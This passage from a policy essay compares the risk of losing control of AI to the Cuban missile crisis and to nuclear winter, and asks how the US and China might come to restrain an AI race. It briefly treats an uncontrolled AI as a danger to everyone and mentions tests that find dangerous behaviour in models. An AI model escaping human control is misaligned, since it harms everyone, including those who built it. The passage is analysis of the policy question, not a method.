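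The RAND argument is more convincing about vulnerability than it would be about parity, because parity was a poor predictor of when the superpowers reached agreements. Waiting for parity in AI could also be risky. Hatz describes a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe in which technology races are particularly dangerous when the competitors are closely matched. Two countries might then become equal enough to negotiate just as they were most tempted to neglect safety.

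The United States and China are already vulnerable to each other's nuclear weapons, which, if Fearon is right, limits what either could gain from a lead in AI. One proposal that Hatz reviews, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", would add a second kind of vulnerability, in which each side could attack its rival's AI infrastructure if the rival tried to achieve dominance. Mueller notes that deliberately leaving American AI exposed to reassure China would be difficult because the industry is so large and has so many overlapping parts.

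An AI that nobody controlled would endanger both countries, even if one were ahead of the other in AI development. But this shared danger would lead to restraint only if both countries believed in it.

### Nuclear winter as a closer parallel

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today's AI Threat* compares AI to the uncertain, spreading effects of a nuclear winter rather than the sudden destruction of a nuclear attack. It warns that comparing AI to an attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race more dangerous. Its examples are social harms such as disinformation and polarisation, and it dismisses fears about "machine overlords." However, the comparison with nuclear winter fits loss of control over AI at least as well as it fits these social harms.

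| | Cuban crisis | Nuclear winter | Loss of control of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| How leaders could know the danger | Their own experience | Climate models | Theory, tests and limited incidents |
| Whom it would strike | Both sides, through retaliation | Attacker and victim, even without retaliation | Potentially everyone, whoever built the system |
| What would start it | A decision or mistake in a confrontation | A war that burned cities | Building or using a powerful system |
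| What experts disputed | How likely war was | How much smoke would rise | Whether it can happen, and how likely it is |

A nuclear winter would follow only from a war that both governments already wanted to avoid, but loss of control could result from better AI, which both governments want. Preventing it would therefore require more of them. Evidence about AI could also improve much faster, because researchers can test AI systems every day, whereas nobody could burn a city to test the smoke estimates. That evidence could either strengthen or weaken the case that AI is dangerous.

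If nuclear winter is the closer parallel, it is a discouraging one, because nobody has traced a particular arms limit to it and the Pentagon cited it to justify weapons it was already buying. Officials can use AI's dangers the same way, as Bessent did when he treated dangerous Chinese models as a reason for American laboratories to stay ahead.

The Cuban missile crisis remains the better parallel for accidental escalation between military systems that use AI, because two governments would confront each other with little time, and a message between them could help.

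Whether leaders fear losing control of AI may depend largely on whose evidence they are willing to believe. Soviet leaders could hear about nuclear winter from Soviet scientists. Similarly, if Chinese researchers found dangerous behaviour in Chinese models, Beijing would find it harder to dismiss them as serving American interests. Even warnings from a domestic source might not be enough, since Trump dismissed those from the head of an American AI company as a way to help China.
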